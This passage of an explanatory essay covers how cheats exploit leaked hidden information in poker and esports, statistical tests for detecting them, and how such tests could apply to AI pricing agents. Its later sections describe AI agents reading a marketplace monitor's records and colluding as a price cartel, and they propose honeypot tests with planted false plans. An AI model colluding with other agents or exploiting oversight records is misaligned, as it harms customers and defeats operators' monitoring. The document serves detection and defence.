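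Delaying the public feed does not stop cheating by people who can see the game live, as the insiders at Absolute Poker and the Counter-Strike coaches could. An organiser can reduce this risk by giving commentators the delayed feed too, and by encrypting the hidden information until the delay is over. Then only the people who must deal with faults during play need the live view, and the organiser can log every time they open it.

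Opponents in these games want to beat each other, so delaying the spectator view prevents cheating through it as long as the information is useless by the time it arrives. Cartel members, by contrast, may use late information to police one another.

### Detecting a leak from results that are too good

A cheat who uses hidden information will usually win too often. Poker players measure this in big blinds, a standard compulsory bet, per 100 hands. Suppose an excellent player wins 10 big blinds per 100 hands in the long run, and luck moves the result of any 100 hands up or down by about 100 (the standard deviation). An account has won 50 per 100 over 10,000 hands, which is 100 blocks of 100 hands. The gap in standard errors is

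z = (50 − 10) / (100 / √100) = 4.

An excellent honest player would do this well by luck about once in 32,000 tries. That isn't conclusive, because a site that checked 100,000 such players would expect to find about three who did. If the account keeps up the same rate for 40,000 hands, z rises to 8, and luck is no longer a realistic explanation.

A careful cheat is much harder to catch. If the account wins only 15 per 100, its advantage over the excellent player is an eighth as large, so it takes 64 times as many hands, or 640,000, to reach the same z of 4. If the cheat divides those hands equally among 117 usernames, the number the regulator found at UltimateBet, each name's z is only about 0.37. The site would have to link the accounts before it could detect the cheating from their results.

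Prosecutors say the shuffling-machine group understood this problem. In messages about a game in which Billups and another player had won improbable hands, one participant suggested they "lose one to cool it down", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Arrests NBA Players, Coaches in Gambling Probes*. The allegation about Billups remains unproven. In 2023, a professional player said on a podcast that the pros considered one such game rigged but had "no recourse", according to Deadline Detroit's *Professional poker player said in 2023 podcast*.

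Individual decisions can reveal a leak much faster than overall winnings. If an honest player would make a call like Potripper's once in 1,000 similar situations and a cheater would make it every time, a single call multiplies the odds that the player is cheating by 1,000. Investigators still have to count the situations where the player could have made a suspicious play and didn't. Otherwise, they can make almost anyone look guilty by picking out a few lucky guesses.

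### How far this applies to AI agents

A marketplace could run a similar test on agent A. Suppose B plans a high or low price by a fair coin flip each round, and A must choose its own price before B's becomes public. Without a leak, A should pick the best reply to B's plan about half the time. The chance that it does so in at least 18 of 20 rounds is

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. The operator would then have good reason to check who had read the monitor's records. The Counter-Strike case suggests keeping those access records for years, since a fault may come to light long after people began using it. They should also be somewhere the monitor's staff can't delete them.

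It is harder to say when a real agent's results are suspiciously good. A poker account can be compared with years of other players' results, but nobody knows how well a new model can predict a rival from public prices. If A and B run the same model, A may predict B's plan by working out what it would do in B's place. An unusually good result could therefore come from skill or similarity rather than a leak.

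The game cases also make detection look easier than it is, because we only know about cheats who got caught. Potripper made an outrageous call, and the self-kibitzers left evidence that one of them considered obvious. Someone who used the same views only a few times a year might never have attracted attention. The search for coaches is less biased because investigators checked recordings of matches that nobody had complained about, but they looked for only one fault.

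Another difference is that most of these cheats were trying to beat the other players, while colluding sellers are trying to help each other. The shuffling-machine group did collude, but its victims were at the table and could notice that they were losing. The victims of a price cartel are customers, who never see the sellers' plans. If A uses leaked information only to check that B is keeping to their agreement, A may just keep its price high every round, and a test for implausibly good replies would find nothing.

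An operator can test AI agents in a way that would be difficult in a card game, by putting a false plan for B, chosen by coin flip, in the monitor's records and seeing whether A responds to it. A can't predict the coin flip from B's habits or by being a copy of B, so the probability that its price would fit the false plan by chance in ten rounds out of ten is one in 1,024. The operator needs to keep the real plans somewhere else, so that the false ones don't mislead its own search for collusion. The test would also catch a cartel member that reads the records to check its partner's loyalty, because a false price cut should provoke it to retaliate.
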